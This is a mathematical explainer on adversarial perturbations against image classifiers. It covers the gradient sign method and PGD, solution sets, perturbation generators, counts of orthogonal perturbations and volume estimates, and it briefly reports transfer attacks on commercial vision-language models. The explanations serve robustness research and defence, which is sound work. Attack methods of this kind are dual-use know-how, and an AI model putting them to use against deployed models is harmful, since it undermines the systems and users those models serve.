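# The non-uniqueness of adversarial perturbations, and how to test whether a generator captures their distribution

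## What an adversarial perturbation is and what counts as a solution

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a trained machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. In images, the change is often too faint for a person to notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard example. GoogLeNet, a neural network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, correctly labels a photograph as a panda, but labels it a gibbon when the pixel values shift by the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

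The weakness remains after a decade of work on it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a field in which researchers publish defences and test them against weak attacks, and stronger attacks then break them. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on openly available models and used them to attack ten leading commercial models that read both images and text. On average, 77.1% of attempts succeeded.

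A great many perturbations usually work for a given model and image. A generator that produces some of them may have found only one kind or all kinds, and we need an exact definition of "work" to tell which.

### Classifier, loss and budget

An image is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has $d = 3{,}072$. The classifier assigns $x$ a probability for each class, and its predicted label $k(x)$ is the class with the highest probability. Training sets the classifier's parameters $\theta$ by lowering a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the classifier assigns a low probability to the correct label $y$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to $y$.

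A perturbation is a vector $\delta$ of the same length as $x$, and the classifier receives $x + \delta$. The budget $\epsilon$ caps its size. Two measures of size dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, each pixel value may change by up to $\epsilon$, independently of the others. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the total change, so an attacker can concentrate most of it in one corner of the image. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, saw both patterns with networks they trained to attack ImageNet classifiers. The $\ell_2$ network produced a bird-like shape at the top left, while the $\ell_\infty$ network spread the change over the whole image.

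*VanillaBench* (2026) lists common budgets from the RobustBench leaderboard: $8/255$ in $\ell_\infty$ or $0.5$ in $\ell_2$ for the small images of CIFAR-10, and $4/255$ in $\ell_\infty$ for ImageNet. Neither CIFAR-10 budget contains the other. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values of an image by $8/255$ has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, well over the limit of 0.5, and one that moves a single value by 0.5 exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ limit by a factor of about 16.

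The budget is a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person". Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) worked with $\ell_\infty$ in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, but called for fuller notions of perceptual similarity. The choice of $\epsilon$ also affects the results. In the tests of *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), attacks that aimed for a chosen wrong answer generally succeeded more often as the budget grew. Their success rate passed 45% on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B but stayed near 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision at every budget. Claims about which perturbations work therefore mean little without the model, the norm and $\epsilon$.

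### How attacks find a perturbation

Goodfellow and colleagues started from a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum $w \cdot x$. Adding $\delta$ to the input changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, the score increases most when each input value moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. If there are $d$ input values and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m d$, so thousands of changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score. Random noise of the same size changes the score much less because its effects mostly cancel.

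A neural network is not a weighted sum, but close to $x$ its loss behaves roughly like one:

$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists how fast the loss rises with each pixel value, and it takes the place of the weights. The same reasoning then gives the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack:

$$\delta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

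Goodfellow and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST and raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white.

The straight-line approximation gets worse with distance from $x$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many short steps and computing a fresh gradient at each. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, write the update as

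$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_S\Big(\delta^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x + \delta^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $S$ is the set of perturbations within the budget, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_S$ moves any point outside $S$ to the nearest point in $S$. In $\ell_\infty$, this clips every entry to $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$. The "descent" in the attack's name refers to the negated loss, since the attack increases the loss itself. With $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = \epsilon/4$, twenty steps reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.81% to zero.

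PGD can start from any point $\delta^0$ in $S$, including the clean image, $\delta^0 = 0$, because every point in $S$ respects the budget. Practitioners usually draw the starting point uniformly at random. The loss over $S$ has many separate peaks, and PGD climbs to one near its start, so Mądry and colleagues surveyed the peaks by running PGD from 100,000 random points around a single image. A random start also helps when the gradient at the clean image is misleading. Some training methods bend the loss surface just around $x$, so that the gradient there points away from adversarial perturbations. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a variant of the one-step attack that avoids this problem by first taking a small random step.

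So two runs of PGD on the same image against the same model can end at two different perturbations, both of which work.

### The solution set

The attacks above are untargeted, so any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack aims for one label $t$ that the attacker picks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives one-step formulas for both, which differ only slightly. The targeted formula replaces $y$ with $t$ and subtracts the gradient's sign instead of adding it, so that the loss for $t$ falls.

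For one image $x$, the untargeted solution set is

$$A(x) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon,\; x + \delta \in [0,1]^d,\; k(x+\delta) \ne k(x)\},$$

where $p$ is 2 or $\infty$ and the middle condition keeps the result a valid picture. The targeted set is

$$A_t(x) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon,\; x + \delta \in [0,1]^d,\; k(x+\delta) = t\}.$$

The classifier gives each perturbed image exactly one label, so $A(x)$ splits without overlap into the sets $A_t(x)$ for all labels $t$ other than $k(x)$. A classifier with the thousand ImageNet classes has 999 such sets for each image, though some may be empty. If a generator's perturbations always give an image the same wrong label, they all lie in one of these sets.

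Some researchers compare the new prediction with the true label $y$ instead of with $k(x)$. Wiyatno and colleagues note that the two versions agree whenever the model classifies the clean image correctly. If the model misclassifies the clean image, changing the prediction might correct the mistake.

A universal perturbation is one fixed vector $v$ that fools the model on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, introduced the idea with two constraints, a limit on the norm and a minimum fooling rate. The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes when $v$ is added:

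$$\mathrm{FR}(v) = \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big(k(x+v) \ne k(x)\big),$$

with $\mu$ the distribution of images. In practice researchers count label changes on a test set. For a required rate $r$, the untargeted and targeted solution sets are

$$U = \{v : \|v\|_p \le \epsilon,\; \mathrm{FR}(v) \ge r\},$$

$$U_t = \{v : \|v\|_p \le \epsilon,\; \Pr_{x \sim \mu}(k(x+v) = t) \ge r\}.$$

The threshold $r$ also determines which perturbations belong to $U$. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a perturbation that fooled the network VGG-F on 93.7% of 50,000 test images, and another that fooled VGG-16 on 78.3%. At $r = 0.75$ both are solutions for their networks, but at $r = 0.8$ only the VGG-F perturbation is. A perturbation in $U$ also need not belong to $A(x)$ for every image $x$. The VGG-16 perturbation lies outside $A(x)$ for more than a fifth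 of the test images.

Membership in each of these sets depends on a pass-or-fail test of the candidate's size and the classifier's output. The test doesn't rank the perturbations that pass, so no single one is the correct answer. Attack algorithms add their own ranking criteria. PGD searches for a perturbation with a high loss, while Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, define the problem as finding the misclassified image closest to the original. A perturbation that differs from PGD's at every pixel, has a lower loss and is further from the clean image still belongs to $A(x)$ if it passes the test.

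In this respect the problem differs from ordinary supervised learning, where every training picture has a label to measure error against. In *NAG*, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) set out to learn the distribution of universal perturbations. They had no samples from that distribution to imitate and knew only that its members fool the classifier.

### Generators

A generator is a network trained to output perturbations. During training, the classifier stays frozen. The generator produces a perturbation, the classifier processes the perturbed image, and the gradient of a loss that decreases as the classifier is fooled flows back through the classifier to update the generator's weights. After training, each new perturbation takes one pass through the generator and no gradient steps.

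Many generators return only one result for each image. Baluja and Fischer trained ten networks against a digit classifier, one for each target digit, with a loss that balanced fooling the classifier against staying close to the original image. As they lowered the weight on closeness from 0.010 to 0.001, the success rate of one design rose from 69.1% to 95.9%, but the altered digits looked less like the originals. The image-dependent network of Poursaeed and colleagues outputs a perturbation, which is then scaled down to fit the budget. Both kinds of network are deterministic, so even one that always fooled the classifier would produce only one member of $A(x)$ per image.

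A generator can return many perturbations for the same $x$ if it also takes an input that varies. Dong and colleagues write theirs as $\delta = g(z; x)$, where $z$ is a vector of random numbers drawn uniformly between $-1$ and $1$. Each draw of $z$ gives another perturbation, so the network defines a probability distribution over perturbations. Without $x$ as an input, the generator produces universal perturbations, as NAG does. The network in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) instead takes an image and a label and outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian for every pixel, and the perturbation is drawn from that Gaussian.

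Random input makes variety possible without making it happen, since a network can learn to ignore $z$. Dong and colleagues give a short argument for why it might. For any distribution $p$ over the allowed set $S$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big] \le \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

because an average cannot exceed the largest value. If training rewards only a high loss, a generator that returns the single worst perturbation every time is already optimal. They therefore added a reward for entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. The usual name for the failure is mode collapse: however the random input varies, the generator produces only a few kinds of output.

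### Reasons for wanting the whole set

The most practical reason is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on perturbed images with their correct labels. A model trained on one attack can learn to resist only the kind of perturbations that attack produces. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on a targeted version of the one-step attack kept 79.86% accuracy against the one-step attack but only 0.12% against PGD. Training on PGD gave 48.26% accuracy, measured against the most damaging of several attacks on each image. Training on learned distributions of perturbations raised that to 50.56% at best, and the versions that used a generator reached about 50%. Most of the protection therefore came from training on a strong attack, and learning a distribution added at most 2.3 percentage points.

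Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained VGG-F on images perturbed with a pool of ten universal perturbations. A new universal perturbation computed for the retrained network still fooled it on 76.2% of test images, down from 93.7% before retraining. The experiment cannot show whether this is because the ten perturbations may have covered too little of the set of universal perturbations or because retraining may have created new weaknesses.

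The full set of perturbations also matters to someone judging how vulnerable a model is. One working perturbation proves that the model can fail, but gives little indication of how many others would work or whether a filter for known patterns would stop them. The set also provides information about the classifier's errors. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their universal perturbations made the classifier assign most images to a few dominant labels, and suggested that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images. A biased sample of perturbations could make such a pattern look stronger or weaker than it is.

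For any of these uses, four properties of a generator matter. Validity is the share of its outputs that belong to the solution set. It differs from the fooling rate, which is the share of images that a single perturbation fools. Diversity is how much the outputs differ from one another by a stated measure. Coverage is how much of the solution set the generator can reach. Calibration is the agreement between how often it samples each part of the set and how often it should.

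A generator can do well on some of the four properties (validity, diversity, coverage and calibration) and badly on others. Suppose the perturbations that fool a model on a photograph of a dog form two families, one leading to "cat" and one to "sofa", and that a good generator should draw on each half the time. A generator that returns only near-copies of one "cat" perturbation has perfect validity but almost no diversity. One that ranges widely within the "cat" family has high diversity but misses every "sofa" perturbation. Another might reach all of both families but return "cat" 99 times in 100, which gives it full coverage and poor calibration. The even split is an assumption, because the pass-or-fail test determines only which perturbations belong to the set, not how often each should appear. Calibration therefore has no meaning until someone states a target distribution.

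## Why many different perturbations fool the same model

A classifier may respond to only a small part of a perturbation that fools it, so the rest can vary without changing the prediction. This is one reason two PGD runs on the same image can end at different perturbations. The argument is exact when the loss is linear, and experiments on trained networks indicate how well it applies to them.

### What a linear loss leaves free

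Write $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ for the gradient at the clean image, and suppose that the label changes once the loss has risen by an amount $\gamma$. If the loss is exactly linear within the budget, a perturbation $\delta$ works whenever

$$\delta \cdot g \ge \gamma.$$

Any perturbation splits into a part along the gradient and a part $u$ at right angles to it:

$$\delta = a\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2} + u, \qquad u \cdot g = 0.$$

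The condition then becomes $a \ge \gamma / \|g\|_2$, which does not depend on $u$. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, $u$ can be any vector orthogonal to the gradient with length at most $\sqrt{\epsilon^2 - a^2}$, provided that the image stays valid. For a CIFAR-10 image, $u$ can vary in 3,071 dimensions.

Suppose that a component of $0.2\epsilon$ along the gradient is enough to fool the model. The free part can then be as long as $0.98\epsilon$, so nearly all of the visible pattern may have no effect on the classifier. Two perturbations that share this component but have opposite free parts of this length both fool the model. The cosine of the angle between them is $0.04 - 0.96 = -0.92$, which means they point in almost opposite directions, since exactly opposite directions have a cosine of $-1$.

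Random noise still rarely works, because the cosine between a random vector and the gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is 0.018, far short of 0.2. There can be many working perturbations even if they fill only a small part of the volume that the budget allows.

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) cites a 2021 proof by Bubeck and colleagues that networks with random weights are almost linear over short distances. Training changes the weights, so the proof does not establish that trained networks are almost linear too. Linear reasoning is still useful for trained networks. The paper's attack, which uses linear reasoning to choose which wrong class to target, ran five times faster than the best existing attack and succeeded more often.

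### How many orthogonal perturbations can work

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measures this freedom by how many perturbations can all fool the model while being orthogonal, meaning at right angles to one another. Orthogonality is a demanding requirement because none of the perturbations can be a mixture of the others.

Their lemma takes a nonzero gradient $g$ in $d$ dimensions and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The largest number of orthogonal vectors $r_1, \dots, r_k$ that satisfy $\|r_i\|_2 \le 1$ and $g \cdot r_i \ge \alpha \|g\|_2$ is

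$$k = \min\big(d,\; \lfloor 1/\alpha^2 \rfloor\big).$$

Two steps establish this. To see that $k$ cannot be larger, stretch each $r_i$ to length 1 and call the result $\hat r_i$. Stretching cannot reduce its component along $g$. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared components of $g$ along orthogonal directions add up to at most its squared length:

$$\|g\|_2^2 \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} (g \cdot \hat r_i)^2 \;\ge\; k\,\alpha^2\,\|g\|_2^2.$$

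Dividing by $\|g\|_2^2$ gives $k \le 1/\alpha^2$, and $d$ dimensions have room for only $d$ orthogonal vectors.

We can construct this many from any $k$ orthogonal unit vectors $e_1, \dots, e_k$. The vector $z = (e_1 + \dots + e_k)/\sqrt{k}$ also has length 1, and its cosine with each $e_i$ is $1/\sqrt{k}$. Rotating the whole set until $z$ points along the gradient $g$ gives every vector in the set that same cosine with $g$, which is at least $\alpha$ because $k \le 1/\alpha^2$.

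For $\alpha = 0.2$, the lemma gives $1/0.04 = 25$ perturbations. Each is about 78 degrees from the gradient, and their sum points exactly along it. For $\alpha = 0.5$, the lemma gives only four.

The value of $\alpha$ depends on the budget. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ whose cosine with the gradient is $\alpha$ raises a linear loss by $\epsilon \alpha \|g\|_2$. Setting this equal to $\gamma$ gives

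$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\epsilon \|g\|_2}, \qquad k = \min\left\{\left\lfloor \left(\frac{\epsilon \|g\|_2}{\gamma}\right)^{2} \right\rfloor,\; d\right\}.$$

So a fraction $\alpha$ of the largest possible rise in loss is enough to change the label. Doubling the budget quadruples the number of orthogonal solutions, up to $d$.

Tramèr and colleagues print the reciprocal, $\epsilon \|g\|_2 / \gamma$, which must be a mistake. An attack along the gradient can succeed only if $\epsilon \|g\|_2 \ge \gamma$, so the printed ratio would be at least 1 for every vulnerable image, and the lemma would allow at most one direction. Their remark that the count grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with $\epsilon$ is inverted in the same way. A follow-up paper, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017), gives the condition as $g \cdot r_i \ge \epsilon \|g\|_2 / \sqrt{k}$, which agrees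 with the corrected formula.

### Counts in trained networks

Perturbations found with a linear approximation might not fool the actual network, so Tramèr and colleagues tested each one on it. They did not know $\gamma$ in advance, so for each image they tried several values and kept the set with the most successful perturbations. They also checked which perturbations transferred, meaning those that also fooled a second network. The experiments used MNIST digits and an $\ell_2$ budget of 5, with one pair of fully connected networks and one pair of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters.

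| | Fully connected pair | Convolutional pair |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal perturbations that fool the first network (average per image) | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Of these, perturbations that also fool the second network | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random points of the spanned space that fool the first network | 99% | 80% |
| Random points of the spanned space that fool the second network | 89% | 63% |

The number of orthogonal perturbations varied widely around these averages, with more than 200 for the most vulnerable inputs. The budget was also large, about three times the average distance to the decision boundary in the attack direction (1.64) for a fully connected network in the same paper.

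The last two rows of the table concern mixtures of the orthogonal perturbations. In the linear model, any mixture with positive weights works once it is scaled to length $\epsilon$, because each perturbation in it raises the loss. Negative weights can lower the loss, so the solutions form something closer to a cone than a full subspace, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* corrects the earlier wording on this point. Tramèr and colleagues describe their test points only as random perturbations in the spanned space. A 99% success rate would be surprising if the weights were positive and negative equally often, because the linear model predicts that at least half of such points fail.

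The figure of 44.28 is also not a reliable count of independent dimensions. After building the orthogonal set, Tramèr and colleagues clipped the perturbed images to keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, and clipping changes a perturbation's direction. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* and found no pair of vectors that was still exactly orthogonal. The 44 perturbations were still different and still worked.

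The lemma covers $\ell_2$ budgets, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* gives an $\ell_\infty$ version. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the strongest linear attack is the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value up or down by exactly $\epsilon$. If $k$ orthogonal perturbations do the same, the smallest of their cosines with the gradient's sign vector is again at most $1/\sqrt{k}$.

A regular Hadamard matrix reaches this limit. It is a square table of $+1$s and $-1$s whose rows are orthogonal and all have the same sum. For $k = 4$, the rows can be

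$$(1,1,1,-1),\quad (1,1,-1,1),\quad (1,-1,1,1),\quad (-1,1,1,1).$$

Repeating one row across the whole image and multiplying it, value by value, by the signs of the gradient gives a perturbation that follows the gradient's sign at three pixel values out of four and opposes it at the fourth. With $k = 100$, each perturbation follows the sign at 55% of the values and opposes it at 45%. It still produces a tenth of the largest possible linear rise in loss, on average over random orderings of the pixel values.

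The same paper applied this construction to 500 ImageNet photographs and Inception v3, a much larger network than those in the MNIST tests. The search stopped at 100 directions per image. For 30% of the images it found more than 50 orthogonal perturbations that worked.

For a version of Inception v3 trained against a one-step attack, about 80% of images had no working perturbation aligned with the gradient at the larger budgets, while most of the others had 90 or more. The zeros come from a misleading gradient, so they do not show that those images had no working perturbations. Adding a small random first step to a one-step attack raised the model's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. A count based on the gradient at the clean image can therefore miss many working perturbations.

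### Beyond the linear model

If the loss were exactly linear, a one-step attack and a multi-step attack under the same $\ell_\infty$ budget would return the same perturbation. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports an average cosine of only 0.13 between the two on the standard Inception v3. The gradient changes direction within the budget, so an attack that follows it step by step reaches a different perturbation.

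Mądry and colleagues explored this wider region by running PGD 100,000 times on each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images. Each run stayed within an $\ell_\infty$ budget and continued until the loss stopped rising. For any one image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers, but the perturbations were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the angles between them were near 90 degrees.

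They also measured the loss along the straight line between pairs of these perturbations. The loss was highest at the two ends and fell by a constant factor in the middle, but it stayed well above the loss at a random point throughout. In a linear model, the loss at the midpoint would be the average of the losses at the two ends. The dip shows that PGD had found separate peaks, although a curved path between them might avoid the dip.

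Some of the perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the clean image. Under the linear model, these would lower the loss, so their success must come from the curvature of the loss surface. Larger perturbations were also less correlated with the gradient. The linear argument therefore explains why many adversarial perturbations exist but does not describe all of them.

These results come from small 2017 networks and only ten images. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) supports the narrow range of losses, at least indirectly, by reporting that random restarts change a model's measured robustness only marginally. An extra run may find a new perturbation, but it seldom fools a model on an image where earlier runs failed. Neither result rules out isolated solutions that gradient methods have trouble reaching, a possibility Mądry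 and colleagues acknowledge.

Searches that use no gradients also find different perturbations for the same image. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a convolutional CIFAR-10 network and an ImageNet ResNet-18 using only the models' output probabilities. Their search raises one randomly chosen pixel value at a time and keeps the change if the attack score does not fall. Once the label changes, the search lowers each altered value as far as it can while the model still gives the wrong label. They ran it with at least 100 random seeds per image. Different seeds altered different pixels, and for many images the size of the perturbation also varied.

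Zarzecki and Arabas conclude that the problem has many local optima. Their results show that the solutions are not unique, but a linear model would produce the same variety. The search would pick different pixels with different seeds, and once the perturbed image lay on the decision boundary, it could not shrink the change to any one pixel without undoing the misclassification. The PGD runs are better evidence of separate peaks because Mądry and colleagues measured the dip in loss between them.

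### Many solutions and many mechanisms

Many perturbations can fool a model through the same mechanism, so the number of perturbations is a poor guide to the number of mechanisms. A mechanism is how a perturbation changes the model's answer, for example by moving the input in a direction to which the model is sensitive, or by activating an internal feature. The 25 orthogonal perturbations in the worked example all rely on one direction, the gradient. In the linear model, subtracting the gradient component from each of them makes all 25 stop working. A defence that made the model insensitive to that direction would also stop all 25.

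Perturbations can share a mechanism even when the angles between them are large. If two perturbations each have a cosine of 0.2 with the same direction and are otherwise unrelated, the cosine between them is $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, an angle of about 88 degrees. The near-right angles between PGD solutions could therefore come from a modest shared component plus a large remainder from the random starting point. Some solutions oppose the clean-image gradient, so this gradient cannot be the direction they all share, but that does not rule out a different shared direction.

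Similar perturbations can also work in different ways. For example, two perturbations of the earlier dog photograph could share a free part of length $0.98\epsilon$, while one has a component of $0.2\epsilon$ towards "cat" and the other has a component of $0.2\epsilon$ towards "sofa", at right angles to the "cat" component. The perturbations would have a cosine of 0.96 and look nearly identical, but they would change the label through different components.

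Tramèr and colleagues constructed a case with two separate mechanisms. They altered MNIST images of 3s and 7s so that the signs of two central pixels also revealed the digit. A linear model cannot use this cue, but a quadratic model can. An ordinary gradient perturbation fooled the linear model, and changing the signs of the two pixels fooled the quadratic one. Neither perturbation worked on the other model, and fooling both models at once required combining the two perturbations. A single network that relied on both cues could have both weaknesses.

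One way to look for more than one mechanism is to search for perturbations one at a time, requiring each to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. In a two-class linear model, the best first choice is the gradient direction, and no perturbation orthogonal to it works. The fully connected MNIST networks behaved similarly. Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 1.00 perturbations with one sequential method and 2.58 with another, compared with 44.28 when they spread the gradient over a set of directions. Most of those 44 perturbations probably drew on the same direction.

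Paiton and colleagues ran a sequential search on larger networks and got a very different result. Their optimiser finds the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then repeatedly looks for the shortest one orthogonal to all those already found. It treats the pixel limits as constraints, so it needs no clipping afterwards. They tested two CIFAR-10 architectures, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70, on 100 images. For every image, the search found 50 orthogonal perturbations, the maximum they had allowed. On MNIST, it found fewer than 30 for over 95% of images.

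A single linear direction cannot explain 50 perturbations of this kind. In a linear model with ten classes, the label depends on nine score differences, one between the right class and each wrong class. Without pixel limits, a sequential search would use up one dimension at each step and run out after nine. Any perturbations beyond the ninth must therefore depend on the network's curvature. The 50 perturbations need not have separate mechanisms, since a curved boundary could expose the same weakness in many directions.

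Many of the perturbations were also short. At the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, each of the first ten reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to zero. They were much less effective against an adversarially trained network. At the same budget, the first reduced its accuracy from 90.83% to 65.4%, and the tenth reduced it to 87.2%.

Without a perturbation budget, the number of dimensions is far larger. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated that the images a CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class vary along about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions. However, most of those images are far from any given photograph.

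Other studies look for directions that perturbations share, mainly using the Jacobian, a table of how fast each network output changes with each input value. Its right singular vectors are orthogonal input directions, ranked by how strongly the output responds to them. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) found that perturbations from multi-step attacks align strongly with the top-ranked direction. Two perturbations strongly aligned with the same direction would be nearly parallel or nearly opposite, unlike the PGD solutions of Mądry and colleagues. How much of a perturbation follows a shared direction evidently depends on the network and the attack.

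*Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) uses several of these directions at once. Its targeted attack aims to put chosen classes at the top of the model's ranking in a chosen order, and builds each perturbation as a weighted sum of right singular vectors. In the linear approximation, at most ten such directions affect a classifier with ten outputs, but there are infinitely many ways to weight them, so a few mechanisms can produce unlimited solutions.

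Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, may be a source of shared mechanisms. The features overlap, so activating one partly activates others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches. They forced all the information about a CIFAR-10 image through a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation changed each class's score. They then compared these changes, excluding those for the original and target classes, with a prediction based only on the final layer's weights.

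The correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.89 when the narrow layer held two numbers and 0.16 when it held ten. The two-number network was a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy on clean images compared with 89.3% for the ten-number network. But the effect also appeared in networks with no narrow layer. Stronger weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and they do not rule out other causes.

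Every perturbation that changes the label in the two-number network has to move the same two numbers, whatever it looks like in pixels, but earlier layers can move those numbers in many ways. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes how an attacker can activate many overlapping features slightly, until their combined interference activates a feature that should have stayed inactive. Different groups of features can produce the same total interference. Two perturbations might therefore use different mechanisms in an early layer and the same one in the last layer, so the number of mechanisms a researcher counts depends on which layer they examine.

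## How large and how connected the solution set is

A set of perturbations can span many independent directions and still have little volume. The worked example above allowed 25 orthogonal solutions, yet its full solution set fills almost none of the space inside the budget. Neither property determines whether the set is connected or split into several pieces. All three properties affect how to test a generator. The number of independent directions indicates how different the outputs can be, and the volume determines whether random sampling can supply solutions for comparison. Gaps between pieces could prevent a search that starts in one piece from reaching the others.

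### Many directions and almost no volume

In the example, a perturbation works if its cosine with the gradient is at least 0.2. For a random direction in $d$ dimensions, a standard bound on the chance of reaching a cosine of $t$ with any fixed direction is

$$\Pr(\cos \ge t) \le e^{-d t^2/2}.$$

With $d = 3{,}072$ and $t = 0.2$, the bound is $e^{-61}$, or about 2 in $10^{27}$. The orthogonal-directions lemma gives 25 directions for the same threshold, and this count, $1/t^2$, does not depend on $d$ once $d$ is at least 25. In 100 dimensions there would still be 25 orthogonal solutions, but the bound on the solution set's share of the sphere would be 14%, so the number of directions is a very poor guide to the volume.

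This explains why noise can fail against a model that is easy to attack. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a version for an image at distance $r$ from a flat decision boundary. If noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius $R \ge r$ around the image, the chance that it changes the label is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

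For a CIFAR-10 image, random noise up to five times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation has about a 3 in $10^{28}$ chance of crossing the decision boundary. An attack that follows the gradient goes straight to that boundary.

They also measured the contrast on trained networks. For each image whose label a gradient attack could change, they drew 2,000 random perturbations at each of several maximum lengths, set as multiples of the length of the attack's perturbation. They counted an image as fooled if any of the 2,000 changed its label. The table gives results on test images. The networks in the first three rows separate two classes at a time, and those rows show medians over the pairs of classes.

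| Images and network | Fooled by the attack | Of these, fooled by noise up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.07% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

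Random noise is far weaker than the attack, as the theorem predicts, but stronger than it would be if the decision boundary were flat. For CIFAR-10, with noise ten times as long as the attack's perturbation, a flat boundary would limit the chance of success to about 1 in 10 million per draw. At that rate, 2,000 draws should fool the classifier on at most one image in 5,000, but they fooled it on two in five. Either the boundaries curve towards the image at those distances or the attack missed much shorter perturbations.

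Sutton and colleagues found that adding noise during training made the networks considerably less accurate but barely less susceptible to attack.

### Estimating a volume too small to sample

Counting how many random perturbations succeed gives an estimate of the solution set's share of the budget, but if that share is 2 in $10^{27}$, the first success takes about $5 \times 10^{26}$ draws on average.

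Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use multilevel splitting instead, a method for rare events that dates from 1951. It needs a score that indicates how close a perturbation is to working. If $z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$ and $c$ is the label of the clean image, the score is

$$s(\delta) = \max_{i \ne c}\,\big(z_i(x+\delta) - z_c(x+\delta)\big).$$

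It is negative while the label holds and reaches zero when another class catches up. With levels $-\infty = L_0 < L_1 < \dots < L_K = 0$, the small probability becomes a product of larger ones:

$$\Pr(s \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr\big(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}\big).$$

The procedure starts with, say, 10,000 random perturbations and sets $L_1$ at the score reached by the best tenth. It discards the rest and copies the survivors until there are 10,000 again. Each copy then takes a random walk, rejecting any step that would leave the budget or bring the score below $L_1$, so the copies spread over the region above that level. Later rounds repeat this with higher levels, until the level reaches zero.

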